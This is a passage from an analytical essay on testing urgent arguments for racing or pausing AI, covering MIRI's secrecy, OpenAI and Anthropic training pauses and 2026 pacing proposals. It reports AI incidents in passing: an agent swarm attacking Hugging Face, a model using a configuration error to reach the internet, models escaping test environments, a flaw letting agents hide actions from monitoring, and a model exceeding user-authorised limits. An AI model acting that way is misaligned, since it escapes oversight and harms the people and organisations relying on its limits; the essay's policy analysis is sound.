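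It is harder to say who gained. MIRI's *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018) announced both the policy and the start of a fundraiser, four days after Soares's post. The fundraiser brought in $946,981 from 345 donors, according to MIRI (2018), above its first target of $500,000 but below its second of $1.2 million. Some donors may have found the secret research exciting and others may have disliked paying for work they couldn't see, so the total doesn't show which effect was larger. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) reported that recruitment was going well, with three more research staff since the previous year's appeal. MIRI also avoided criticism, and its researchers spent less time writing papers.

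Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the policy would be useful if only because it would show the community what happened when a research group adopted it. In December 2020 MIRI announced that the new research had largely failed. Published research often fails too, but outsiders can see why and avoid repeating the work. By 2024 MIRI had turned to policy and public outreach. A reader of *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* welcomed the change because they thought technical work was very unlikely to make AI safe in time.

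MIRI had another reason for disclosing so little, besides the fear of helping others build dangerous AI. In *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a staff member explained that MIRI didn't publish complete lists of its outputs and budget because it wanted to be able to try unusual projects without justifying each one, not because of the research policy. MIRI was asking for money only from donors who accepted that. Separating the two reasons is helpful because a donor can reject the second without having to judge how dangerous the research is.

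### The GPT-4 report

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report left out the model's size and design, the hardware and computing power used, and how OpenAI had assembled the data and trained the model. The report cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models as reasons, but didn't say which reason applied to which omission.

Sutskever told The Verge that competition was the more important reason for secrecy about GPT-4 for the time being, though he expected safety to become more important. His account is believable because safety would have been the more flattering explanation. OpenAI gained a commercial advantage from making GPT-4 harder to copy. It may also have had a legal interest in secrecy, since several copyright holders later sued it over its training data.

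The safety reason had some merit, because a recipe for GPT-4 would also have helped people who wanted to misuse such a model. But combining it with the commercial reason makes both harder to challenge. OpenAI can answer a critic who calls a particular detail harmless by citing competition, and one who objects to commercial secrecy by citing safety. It could have listed what it was withholding for each reason without revealing the details themselves.

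Unlike MIRI's research, GPT-4 was available to anyone, so outsiders could check what it could do. But they couldn't check how much more computing power or data OpenAI would need for the next advance, which is what someone trying to estimate a deadline would have most wanted to know.

### Finding a trusted third party

People who can't share their evidence can still say something about it. One of Taylor's readers suggested publishing a full forecast, with a probability for each date, and saying roughly how much of it depended on reasons the forecaster couldn't share. Another objected that if someone can safely give only three of their five reasons, listeners may mistake the three for the whole case and think it weaker than it is. Saying that two reasons are missing would help, though listeners would still have to guess how strong those two were.

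The other proposed remedy was to show the evidence to someone both sides trust. A reader doubted that such people exist, because those he thought of as generally trusted often owed their reputation to private impressions, such as a friend's remark that they seemed sensible. The reply was that two people who disagree only need to find a third they both trust, not someone everyone trusts. That may work for the laboratory's board, which has perhaps a dozen members, but it is much harder when the audience is the public or a foreign government.

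It also matters who chooses the reviewer, because filtering weakens an endorsement just as it weakens a warning. If the reviewer is as reliable as the disinterested analyst, an endorsement should raise the board's estimate of the chance that the secret evidence is strong from 20 to 67 per cent. But if the head quietly consults five such reviewers and mentions only one who was convinced, the estimate should rise only to 38 per cent. The board should choose the reviewer itself, or insist on hearing from everyone who reviewed the evidence.

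A participant in a later discussion of MIRI suggested separating the decision to fund secret research from the decision to believe it. A donor might reasonably support a researcher with a good public record who says some of their work is too dangerous to share. But other people shouldn't change their plans because of conclusions they can't examine. Following this advice would have protected MIRI's work and still left Taylor free to publish her forecast.

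Two AI companies have now promised a form of third-party checking. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within the company. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to match the commitment. As of 7 October neither company appeared to have announced that its evaluators had started work, so it is too early to tell who will choose them, how much they will see and whether they will be able to publish findings that the company dislikes.

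Even good evaluators could check only part of a closing-window argument. An evaluator inside Anthropic could find out what its unreleased models can do and whether its staff take safety problems seriously, but would learn little about how far behind a Chinese laboratory was. Evaluators could learn more about the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI if both companies admitted the same evaluators or let their evaluators compare findings. They could then tell each company's board how large the gap was without revealing either company's methods to the other.

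## Urgency as a reason to halt or regulate AI at once

Amodei promised to admit evaluators in an essay whose main demand was that the whole industry slow down. Executives, scientists and campaigners made several such demands in 2026. Their arguments have the same structure as the arguments for racing, and some of these people would also benefit if others believed them.

### The warnings of 2026

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, counted 1,224 signatures a day later. The signatories wrote that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for anyone to understand or control. Because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, they asked the American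 government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately limiting the speed of automated AI development.

The signatories' only deadline was "close", and their main evidence was what the companies themselves believe. One of them, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, added that many experts think an intelligence explosion is plausible within two years. But the case for their request doesn't depend on a precise deadline. As Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, they wanted tools ready in case a slowdown ever becomes necessary. Suppose the tools take two years to build, and there is a 10 per cent chance that governments will need them by then. Starting now makes sense if the work costs less than a tenth of the harm the tools would prevent. A halt to all training would have to prevent far more harm to be justified, because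 it would delay the benefits of AI whether or not the danger was real.

The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the signatories disagree. One OpenAI researcher wanted the option of an indefinite ban on AI development, while another said he wasn't in favour of stopping. Nate Soares of MIRI thought the wording far too soft. He said experts disagree about whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2 to 20 per cent or above 90 per cent, and that officials would close a bridge at once if engineers disagreed about it in this way. Mowshowitz thought the vagueness was deliberate and worth it because it attracted more signatures. The vagueness also makes each signature weaker evidence of what the signatory believes.

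Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave a more definite deadline. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He cited as evidence the attack and a sharp acceleration in AI progress since the summer, which he attributed mainly to AI helping to build its successors.

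Outside investigators have since supported part of this. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, METR spent nearly three months inside Anthropic and estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. But the estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Amodei's figure of 6 to 12 months is his own judgement, since nobody has measured how soon a swarm could seize the internet.

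He asked companies to slow down rather than stop. He thought that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. Gaining that much time could require a drastic slowdown. If models would reach the critical level in nine months at the present pace, companies would have to slow to about 43 per cent of that pace to gain one year, and to 27 per cent to gain two. Returning to the pace of a year earlier, before the doubling that METR found, would gain only nine months. If the critical level is three years away, slowing to 75 per cent of the present pace would gain a year.

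Amodei thinks that a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers couldn't have learned much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones they had then. This fits the economists' result that waiting is valuable only if people learn something from it. He says less about why another year or two would be enough. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes Anthropic can build AI safely, or why he expects to find out in time if it can't.

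Geoffrey Hinton told reporters and Congress in 2026 that perhaps a year remains. He is worth listening to because he pioneered methods behind modern AI and no longer works for an AI company. But he could mean a year until any of several events, and nobody can measure how far away they are, so his figure is a judgement.

A one-year deadline would also rule out some remedies. Congress seldom passes a major law that quickly, and a treaty with China would probably take longer. Someone who takes Hinton's remark literally should therefore favour steps that companies or the president could take immediately. Amodei also wrote that passing laws takes time, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that he wanted companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime.

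### Who gains from alarm

In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to achieve regulatory capture, which means getting rules that serve the company instead of the public. Large companies can benefit from expensive rules if the rules burden smaller competitors more. If safety testing costs every developer $20 million a year, that is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company that brings in $20 billion and 20 per cent for one that brings in $100 million. Sacks had an interest as well, since venture capitalists do better when start-ups face fewer rules.

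After Amodei's essay, Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* responds with economist George Stigler's theory that industries usually acquire their own regulation. By that theory, AI leaders are asking for rules they expect to benefit from.

The charge is more convincing for some rules than for others. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, proposed laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, limit how far AI can improve itself, and control the pace of frontier development. Small companies would be exempt, but a challenger just behind the leaders would have to pay for the same assessments and tests with much less money. The charge is less convincing for a speed limit. Amodei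 wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build the next one, which would set the leaders back most because their followers could use the time to catch up. However, he also wants to keep advanced chips from China, which would make it harder for Chinese developers to catch up.

Anthropic's lobbying is better evidence of what it wants than the essays are. According to Tech Trenches, Politico reported in October that the company had been promoting a draft bill in Congress. The bill would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, and let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model. The department would have had to show an imminent risk of over a billion dollars in damage or over 50 people killed or seriously injured. Anthropic soon said it would change the language on state laws, and Amodei wrote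 in November that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. The draft may have been what Anthropic preferred or what it thought Congress would pass, but it was weaker than what Amodei later asked for in public.

A second charge is that AI companies' warnings serve as advertising for their products. In June, Anthropic proposed a global mechanism for slowing AI. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think it was a genuine call to slow down (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). Tech Trenches found that Anthropic's warnings repeatedly appeared close to product launches and fundraising. The June proposal came three days after the company confidentially filed to sell shares, Amodei's September essay came ten days before a new model, and his November essay came 11 days after the shares began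 trading.

This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic is nearly always close to such an event. Between 22 September and 19 November it released new models twice, published its prospectus and listed its shares. If it has one such event every 30 days, an essay published on a random date would fall within 11 days of one about 77 per cent of the time, and three essays would all do so about 45 per cent of the time. Even if deliberate timing would always produce this pattern, the pattern would be only about twice as likely with deliberate timing as without it.

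Campaigners and research institutes need money and attention too, and both tend to increase when people are frightened. A group that concluded AI was safe would have to tell its donors their money was no longer needed. Politicians can also benefit from this fear. In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), lawmakers said coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, and introduced themselves as the people behind the country's three strongest state laws on frontier AI safety.

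We can't judge from any of these interests how close the danger is. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto mentions the theory that Amodei's September essay was marketing for the share offering, but sets it aside because he thinks the plan has flaws even if Amodei is sincere.

### What the speakers gave up

Most people probably risked little by signing the July letter. Amodei had signed it, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. At the end of the first day, signatories made up about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google's, which may partly reflect how welcome the letter was at each company. Some people still seem to have expected trouble, since 267 of the 1,134 signatories were anonymous when the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list in *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July.

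OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gave two reasons for slowing down: the Hugging Face attack, and early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might be a critical hacking risk under the company's own safety policy. OpenAI had paused one kind of training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company also moved resources to safety.

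OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said an attack had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A company that cared only about money would probably have paused too, since a second attack could have brought lawsuits and hostile legislation. The pause is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI sincerely fears AI. If a company that sincerely feared AI would pause 95 per cent of the time after such an attack, and a purely commercial one 80 per cent of the time, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.2.

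An incident also prompted the next pause. In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, so OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. The company resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

OpenAI used the pause well. According to its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, OpenAI had its strongest models attack its own defences. The models found several ways to escape, and OpenAI fixed the flaws before training resumed. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, separately reported flaws from an earlier review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times'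 *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) noted that the two groups hadn't verified this. The pause was sensible, but 11 days is too short to show that OpenAI would accept a large loss for safety.

OpenAI gave up more when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. Reuters reported that in internal tests the model didn't reliably stay within the limits its users had authorised. No public disaster forced the decision, and OpenAI risked losing waiting customers to a rival. But businesses might not have wanted a model that exceeded its authority, and OpenAI could keep selling the previous version of Astra. The decision is better evidence of caution than the pauses, though a company that cared only about profit might have made it too.

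Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks in the summer, after its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. Amodei said the company had also held back Mythos, one of its most capable models, from February to June. He thought this had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If his own estimate is accurate, this delay sacrificed more than any of the others.

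In his November essay, Amodei announced another delay. Anthropic would put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei said no specific incident had caused the delay. He called six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead.

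Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when training starts. The company had also disclosed the delay in its 26 October prospectus, which listed safety measures as a risk to revenue and said the company was protecting the model's weights from theft. The weights are among its most valuable assets, so part of the delay served its shareholders directly. Anthropic also kept selling its existing products.

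The prospectus makes it harder to dismiss the delay as an invention, because a false statement to investors can bring legal penalties. The timing also counts against the theory that Anthropic invented the delay to sell shares. The company had already raised $81 billion when Amodei presented the delay as a safety measure, and before the sale it had described the delay to buyers as a risk. The shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the essay, but this doesn't show how investors felt about the delay, because a major index was adding the shares that evening, which forced some funds to buy.

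### The case against slowing down together

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied in September that the industry doesn't need to slow down together. ETV Bharat reported that he pointed to Meta's delay of its Muse model over safety and security concerns. If the danger comes from faults in particular models, he may be right that each company can test its models and hold back the unsafe ones. But the signatories of the July letter, including Meta's chief scientist, were worried about what happens when every company speeds up at once and none can risk stopping. Meta's delay of one model doesn't address that worry.

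Zuckerberg has a fairly clear interest in opposing a common limit, because Meta is trying to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI and the limit would give its competitors and the government some control over its plans. But a limit on the leaders alone might help Meta, so his opposition doesn't follow automatically from Meta being behind.

A joint slowdown may also be impossible to enforce. The New Indian Express notes that the 1963 test ban treaty prohibited only the nuclear tests that other countries could detect from a distance, not those underground. A slowdown would be similarly hard to check, because nobody outside a data centre can tell whether its computers are training a new model or answering users' questions.

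The newspaper also sees a conflict in Amodei's plan, in which the United States would slow down and widen its lead over China at the same time. It cites a mathematical model of a two-player race in which the leader pauses while the follower sprints to overtake. In that model, the sprint ends when the follower comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but restricting its chips doesn't end it. According to Alberto, China's government dismissed the plan as a "Cold War playbook".

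By early December, nearly half the time allowed by the shorter of Amodei's two deadlines had passed, and none of his proposals had become law. He had still not called for a halt, which he considered "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, though Mowshowitz thought they had less access than promised. It had also said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research into more capable ones.

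On 30 November OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked other developers to promise the same. Tech Trenches noted that OpenAI set no threshold or timetable and named nobody to enforce the promise. A company can make a promise this vague without giving anything up.

### What counts as evidence

Some critics think the case for urgent action fails whatever the motives behind it, because arguments for short timelines lack the kind of evidence that governments normally require. One of them, who has reviewed papers for computer science conferences, complains that these arguments rely on stories and improvised models. A story about how AI takes over can seem convincing because each event leads naturally to the next, but another writer could give the same story a different ending. The critic compares the models to forecasts for a new railway, in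 which supporters and opponents each choose the assumptions that produce the answer they want.

The critic also objects when people conclude more than the evidence supports. Rapid progress on programming tasks, for example, doesn't show that AI will progress equally fast elsewhere, because most other work can't be checked automatically the way programs can. The critic concludes that drastic action needs stronger evidence, preferably from studies that other researchers have tried to repeat.

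The main reply is that sceptics apply the demand for peer-reviewed evidence selectively. They rarely ask for peer-reviewed proof that it is safe to continue developing AI, although continuing is also a decision with consequences. Peer-reviewed findings in several fields have proved hard to replicate, so peer review doesn't guarantee much. AI researchers also invented benchmark tests to measure progress in general, not to support short timelines.

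The critic answers that peer review doesn't guarantee a study is right, and that the real test is how well it survives criticism after publication. The critic adds that money spent on AI risk could instead go to something with well-established benefits, such as treating disease in poor countries. That is a good argument about how charities should spend money, but it is less relevant to a government deciding whether AI companies should wait 60 days, because the time can't be redirected to treating disease.

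The optimiser's curse is a stronger reason for caution. Someone who picks the best-looking of many uncertain options will usually be disappointed, because that option probably looked best partly because of error. People should therefore lower their estimates of uncertain options, but an uncertain option can still be the best after this correction. For example, an investment that returns between 0 and 10 per cent may well be better on average than one that reliably returns 1 or 2 per cent.

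The critic wrote before the Hugging Face attack, and the evidence has since improved. Outside investigators have documented what the agents did and how much faster Anthropic is working. Their findings refute the claim that the only evidence is stories. They don't establish that a botnet will seize the internet within a year, so a policy that depends on that prediction still relies on somebody's judgement.

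### A pause at any date

Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, wants an indefinite pause on developing more powerful models until it is safe to proceed. She thinks people spend too much time on timelines. In her view, the risk has been too high and too close for at least two years, so a new forecast shouldn't change what campaigners do. She suspects that a plan that would change with every new forecast is too fragile to be worth pursuing.

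She has also seen people give up good projects because the projects wouldn't reach their full effect until 2029, then spend months looking for a quicker project, only to find a worse one. Suppose a slow project would do 1 unit of good in 2027, 2 in 2028 and 6 in 2029, while a quick one would do 2 each year. If work done in 2029 has only a 50% chance of mattering, the slow project is still worth 6 on average and the quick one 5. Someone who treats the median forecast as the date the world ends would ignore 2029 and wrongly choose the quick project.

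One reader agreed that people rely too much on a single median date but thought better forecasts were still very useful, because most people with power over AI don't yet believe that anything dramatic will happen this decade, and careful forecasts have persuaded some of them to pay attention. Elmore replied that forecasts frighten newcomers and lead people to argue over dates instead of facing the main evidence. The reader answered that a specific forecast can also make people less fatalistic, and that published models sometimes give later dates than those discussed inside AI companies.

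Elmore's position depends partly on timing, because she says the danger is "too close". If dangerous AI were certainly 80 years away, a pause today would give up decades of benefits for very little safety. But her argument works about equally well whether dangerous AI arrives in 2027 or 2035, so disproving a 2027 forecast would barely weaken it. An opponent would do better to argue that the risk is small, that a pause couldn't be enforced, or that a pause would do more harm than good.

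It would be unfair to call Elmore dishonest or biased merely because she supports the same policy after every forecast. Leading a group that campaigns for a pause gives her a reason to prefer an argument that new forecasts can't weaken, but the argument may still be sound. Amodei, by contrast, has to defend his dates, because he thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023 and is necessary now. A campaigner gives the public a reason that isn't her own if she privately agrees with Elmore but says we must pause because AGI will arrive in 2027. If 2027 passes without AGI, her listeners may reasonably conclude that the case for a pause has failed, even though she never thought it depended on the date.

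## Questions that test an urgent argument

The laboratory's board can't know what the head is thinking or visit the rival, but it can ask these eight questions. They apply equally to someone who wants to race and someone who wants to halt.

1. Would the speaker want the same action if the deadline were decades away?
2. Does the deadline have a date, and if an earlier date passed, did the advice change?
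3. What observation would show that the window isn't closing, and is anyone looking for it?
4. Can someone independent see the evidence?
5. Is the step to be skipped really what causes the delay?
6. Does the speaker accept the costs that the same urgency implies?
7. Does the favoured action itself shorten the time available?
8. Does the exceptional permission end on a stated date or condition?

Question 1 draws on ideas from Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord. Question 3 generalises Belfield's advice to check whether there is a race, and question 5 turns one of Abiri's three assumptions into a question. Question 7 draws on Critch and Mateusz, who warned that preparing to win a race can speed it up. Questions 2, 4, 6 and 8 have no single author and, like the list as a whole, are a new synthesis.

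### Moving the deadline

Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Bottom Line*, imagines two sealed boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Signs such as a blue stamp make a box more or less likely to be the right one. The owner of box B hires a clever arguer, who writes at the bottom of a page that box B contains the diamond, then fills the space above with every sign that favours box B. A curious person instead lists the signs for both boxes first, then writes a probability underneath. The two pages may look much the same, but different signs would have changed only the curious person's conclusion, because the arguer would have argued for whichever owner hired them.

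Question 1 checks whether the deadline influences the speaker's advice in this way. If the head would have asked for an early release even if the rival were decades behind, the rival's progress isn't the head's real reason. This is a fact about the speaker, so it doesn't show whether any of the five premises is true.

A biased head can easily claim that the review would stay if there were no hurry, so it helps to ask how far behind the rival would have to be for the head to keep it. In the earlier example, a 30-day review was worth keeping if the window was longer than 300 days. A head who has weighed the delay against the value of the review should be able to give a similar figure, which the board can refer to when a new estimate arrives. If the head once believed that the rival was far behind, the advice the head gave then is even better evidence.

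Sincere people can fail question 1 because they have other good reasons, as Elmore does for wanting a pause at almost any date.

In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) proposed a related check for people who resist change. Their example was a safe way of raising human intelligence. Many people think this would have bad consequences overall, so Bostrom and Ord ask them whether lowering intelligence would be good. Anyone who thinks both changes would be bad has to explain why the present level is better than the levels on either side of it. If they can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. Most quantities could take many values, and there are few from which a small change in either direction makes matters worse, so it would be a coincidence if the current value were one of them.

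The head could use this test on the board. If a director opposes both cutting the two-month review to one month and extending it to three, she should be able to explain why it should stay at two. She may have a good answer, since Bostrom and Ord accept that the status quo can pass the test. The second month might catch many flaws and the third very few, or the cost of reorganising the testers might outweigh any gain. The test also applies to people who would object to both faster and slower AI progress. Bostrom and Ord note that it is less conclusive for large changes, and at least one philosopher has since argued that it is useful in fewer situations than they thought.

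Changing one fact at a time can also separate reasons that a speaker has combined. Amodei has given three reasons for not wanting to stop AI development: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that developers can build AI safely. Mowshowitz, repeating a request from Scott Alexander, wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if it bound everyone. If he said yes, the disagreement would be about whether such a pause is possible. If he said no, the other two reasons would have to justify continuing even if authoritarian states had also stopped.

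### Dates that pass

When a speaker gives a date for the deadline, listeners know when to check the claim. If the date turns out to be wrong, the speaker's response shows whether the advice ever depended on it. Question 2 therefore tests both the first premise, that there is a deadline, and the speaker's willingness to learn.

In mid-2025 a LessWrong writer called Valentine proposed such a check in *Consider chilling out in 2028*. He thought people worried about AI should seriously reconsider their focus on doom if the situation in January 2028 felt "basically like it does today". He compared this to a stop-loss order, which investors place in advance to sell if a price falls to a set level, because they may not want to sell when the time comes. He suspected that people would otherwise conclude in 2028 that AGI was still just around the corner and carry on as before. He thought some of the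 alarm might come from old emotional pain instead of the evidence, though he wasn't sure, and he accepted that the danger was real.

The first reply objected to the date. Most people the reader knew with reasonably short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period, so an uneventful 2028 wouldn't surprise them. How much an uneventful 2028 should change anyone's mind depends on the probabilities forecasters gave. Suppose one forecaster gives a 20 per cent chance that AI will transform the world before 2028, a sceptic gives 2 per cent, and a listener thinks the two are equally likely to be right. If nothing happens, the listener should still be 45 per cent confident in the forecaster. If the forecaster had said 90 per cent, the listener's confidence should fall to 9 per cent.

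The other weakness, which Valentine admitted, is that he never defined what would count as the same situation. He quoted a friend who compared the talk about AI risk to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise in pitch forever while repeating. If that is right, how alarming things feel in 2028 will be a poor measure of whether the situation has changed. Another reader predicted that both sides would claim in 2028 to have been right. After the events of 2026, few people would say that nothing had changed, but that judgement would also be more convincing if someone had written down in 2025 which changes would count.

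An honest forecaster can fail question 2 by refusing to name a single date, or by keeping the same advice after a quiet year because the danger is still likely enough to justify it. A biased forecaster can pass by choosing a date so distant that missing it won't embarrass them, or can explain a missed date by claiming that their warning prevented the disaster. Valentine expected this difficulty with *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, and hoped people would decide in advance how to tell a prediction that changed the outcome from one that was wrong.

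### Looking for evidence

The third question also tests whether there is a deadline, but the board can answer it without waiting for a date to pass. The board could ask the head what signs there would be if the rival were two years behind. For example, the rival might still be hiring for basic roles, or its customers might be signing long contracts for the old model. If the head can't think of any signs, the estimate probably didn't come from observing the rival. Otherwise, the board should ask whether anybody has looked for them.

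Some real dangers give little warning, so a sincere speaker may be unable to name any evidence that would reassure them. Someone who fears that an AI system will hide its abilities until it is ready to act can't rely on its good behaviour, and may not know what else to look for. A biased speaker can pay for a search that was never likely to find anything, or name an observation that nobody is able to make. General Groves's standard for ruling out a German bomb was nearly that hard to meet.

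The question of who can see the evidence applies to every factual premise, though people usually ask it about the deadline. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei admitting, of Anthropic's long safety reports, that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". His remedy was to let evaluators work inside the company. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that they could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information but not a finding that was merely unfavourable.

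A listener can also ask whether the evaluators are independent. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* points out that METR, which claims to take no money from AI companies, gets some of its funding from the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. The magazine also reports that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. These ties give a listener who distrusts Anthropic a reason to want a third evaluator, preferably one that both sides trust, though they don't show that either evaluator has got anything wrong.

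A biased speaker can pass question 4 by choosing a friendly evaluator or sharing only evidence that doesn't matter. A company might also prepare one document for outsiders and use another itself. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic wrote a separate safety framework to comply with California's AI safety law, alongside the policy it treats as its real one. A sincere speaker may fail the question because their evidence is too dangerous to share, or because they work for a small group that no qualified reviewer has time to help.

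### Examining the favoured action

Suppose the head is right about the six months and the review takes 60 days, but the chips that the laboratory needs to run the new model for customers won't arrive for another 50 days. Skipping the review would then save only ten days. Question 5 tests the third and fourth premises, which concern whether the favoured action would work in time and whether a milder one would be enough. Here the laboratory could start the review at once and shorten it by ten days, or accept the small delay.

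The head might sincerely blame the review because it is the most visible step, or because it is one of ten steps that each cause part of the delay. A head who wants to be rid of the review can also make it cause the delay by keeping the testers away from the model until everything else is ready, so the board should ask who decided to put the review last. When the favoured action is a slowdown, speed is what would be given up, so a listener should ask whether speed is what prevents safety work from keeping up. If that work is short of staff, or nobody knows what to try, extra months may not help much.

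Question 6 is about the speaker. A head who believes that a hostile rival will dominate the world in six months should also want to spend heavily on security against theft, even though this would annoy the staff and reduce profits. The board should be suspicious if the head's urgency only justifies things that the head already enjoys doing. Mowshowitz makes the same complaint in *AI #195* under the heading "If you fully believed that, you would act differently".

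Jacob Coxon accepted such a cost. He resigned from Anthropic in 2026, saying that the industry was gambling with people's lives, and by November he had pledged to donate his shares in the company. Amodei's position was more comfortable, since in September, as Infobae noted, he committed Anthropic to accepting evaluators but not to slowing down alone. Mint's *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* noted that his call came when the company was believed to be close to perhaps the largest share sale in history. A sincere person can still fail this question, because a company that thinks slowing down alone is useless has no reason to do it, and an employee who fears AI may have children to support. Accepting a cost doesn't rule out motivated reasoning either.

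The favoured action may also use up the time it was meant to save, for example if the rival responds by dropping its own review. This matters to the third premise and to the fifth, which compares the action's drawbacks with what it saves. Valentine argues that many efforts to reduce the risk from AI either did not affect the speed of AI progress or increased it, and that the rationality training organisation he had helped with arguably played a key role in inspiring Elon Musk to create OpenAI. He gives little evidence for this, but it shows how a sincere warning could fail question 7, by drawing in people who see an opportunity in the danger.

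The usual worry about a slowdown in the United States is that China would use the time to catch up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are about six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American work. It concludes that limits on American computing power would probably shrink the lead but not eliminate it. Holding back finished models for longer might not shrink the lead at all, because Chinese developers would have fewer new models to learn from. If these estimates are right, a slowdown would shrink the American lead by less than people fear and give everyone more time before dangerous AI arrives.

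A speaker who doesn't want to find a problem can assume that rivals will ignore the action. That assumption is hard to refute at the time, because rivals seldom announce why they have sped up. An action that fails question 7 may still be right. For example, a country that begins to fortify its border may provoke an earlier attack but be much better able to survive it.

Question 8 tests the fourth premise again, since a permission that outlasts the emergency goes further than the emergency requires. The head could ask to skip the review for this model only, or until the rival agrees to keep its own review. A speaker may not know when a danger will end, so a missing end date doesn't prove bad faith. In that case, a date for reviewing the permission would serve most of the same purpose. A biased speaker can promise an end date and count on renewing the permission, or choose a condition that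 will never be met. It also helps to ask who decides on renewal and whether the permission lapses if they do nothing.

Amodei's plan would have the American government exempt AI companies from competition law while they coordinate a slowdown, since competitors normally can't agree to limit what they produce. Even someone who supports the slowdown could want the exemption to expire, because companies may find it useful for other purposes.

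A listener who has asked all eight questions still needs to ask directly whether the loss would be permanent, which is the second premise, and whether anybody could enforce the favoured action. Amodei concedes, according to The New Indian Express, that companies may be able to get around limits on inputs such as computing power.

### Two cases side by side

The table applies the questions to the argument that competition with China required a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and to Amodei's call for a slowdown.

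| Question | Moratorium on state laws (2025) | Amodei's slowdown (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Same action without the deadline? | Probably. Fifty sets of rules would be a burden whatever China did. | No for the slowdown, which he thought made little sense in 2023. Yes for testing and audits, which he already wanted. |
| 2. Dated, and revised if missed? | Loosely. The nearest thing to a date was 2030, which hasn't passed. | Yes. The date is March to September 2027, which hasn't passed. |
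| 3. Could an observation refute it? | In principle, a secure American lead. The slogans set no threshold. | In principle, tests in which swarms of agents fail to spread. Outsiders have measured the pace of progress but not this. |
| 4. Independent access to evidence? | Yes for released models, little for unreleased Chinese ones. | Partial. Evaluators have started work, with less access than he promised. |
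| 5. Right cause of delay? | Mostly not. Rules on hiring software hardly slow frontier models. | Partly. Researchers could use the time, but he hasn't shown that a year or two is enough. |
| 6. Accepts the costs? | Not in the provision, which put no new duties on AI companies. | Some. Anthropic delayed models but kept selling others. |
| 7. Shortens the time? | Possibly, by giving Chinese developers more to copy. | Probably not for dangerous AI. It may shorten the American lead. |
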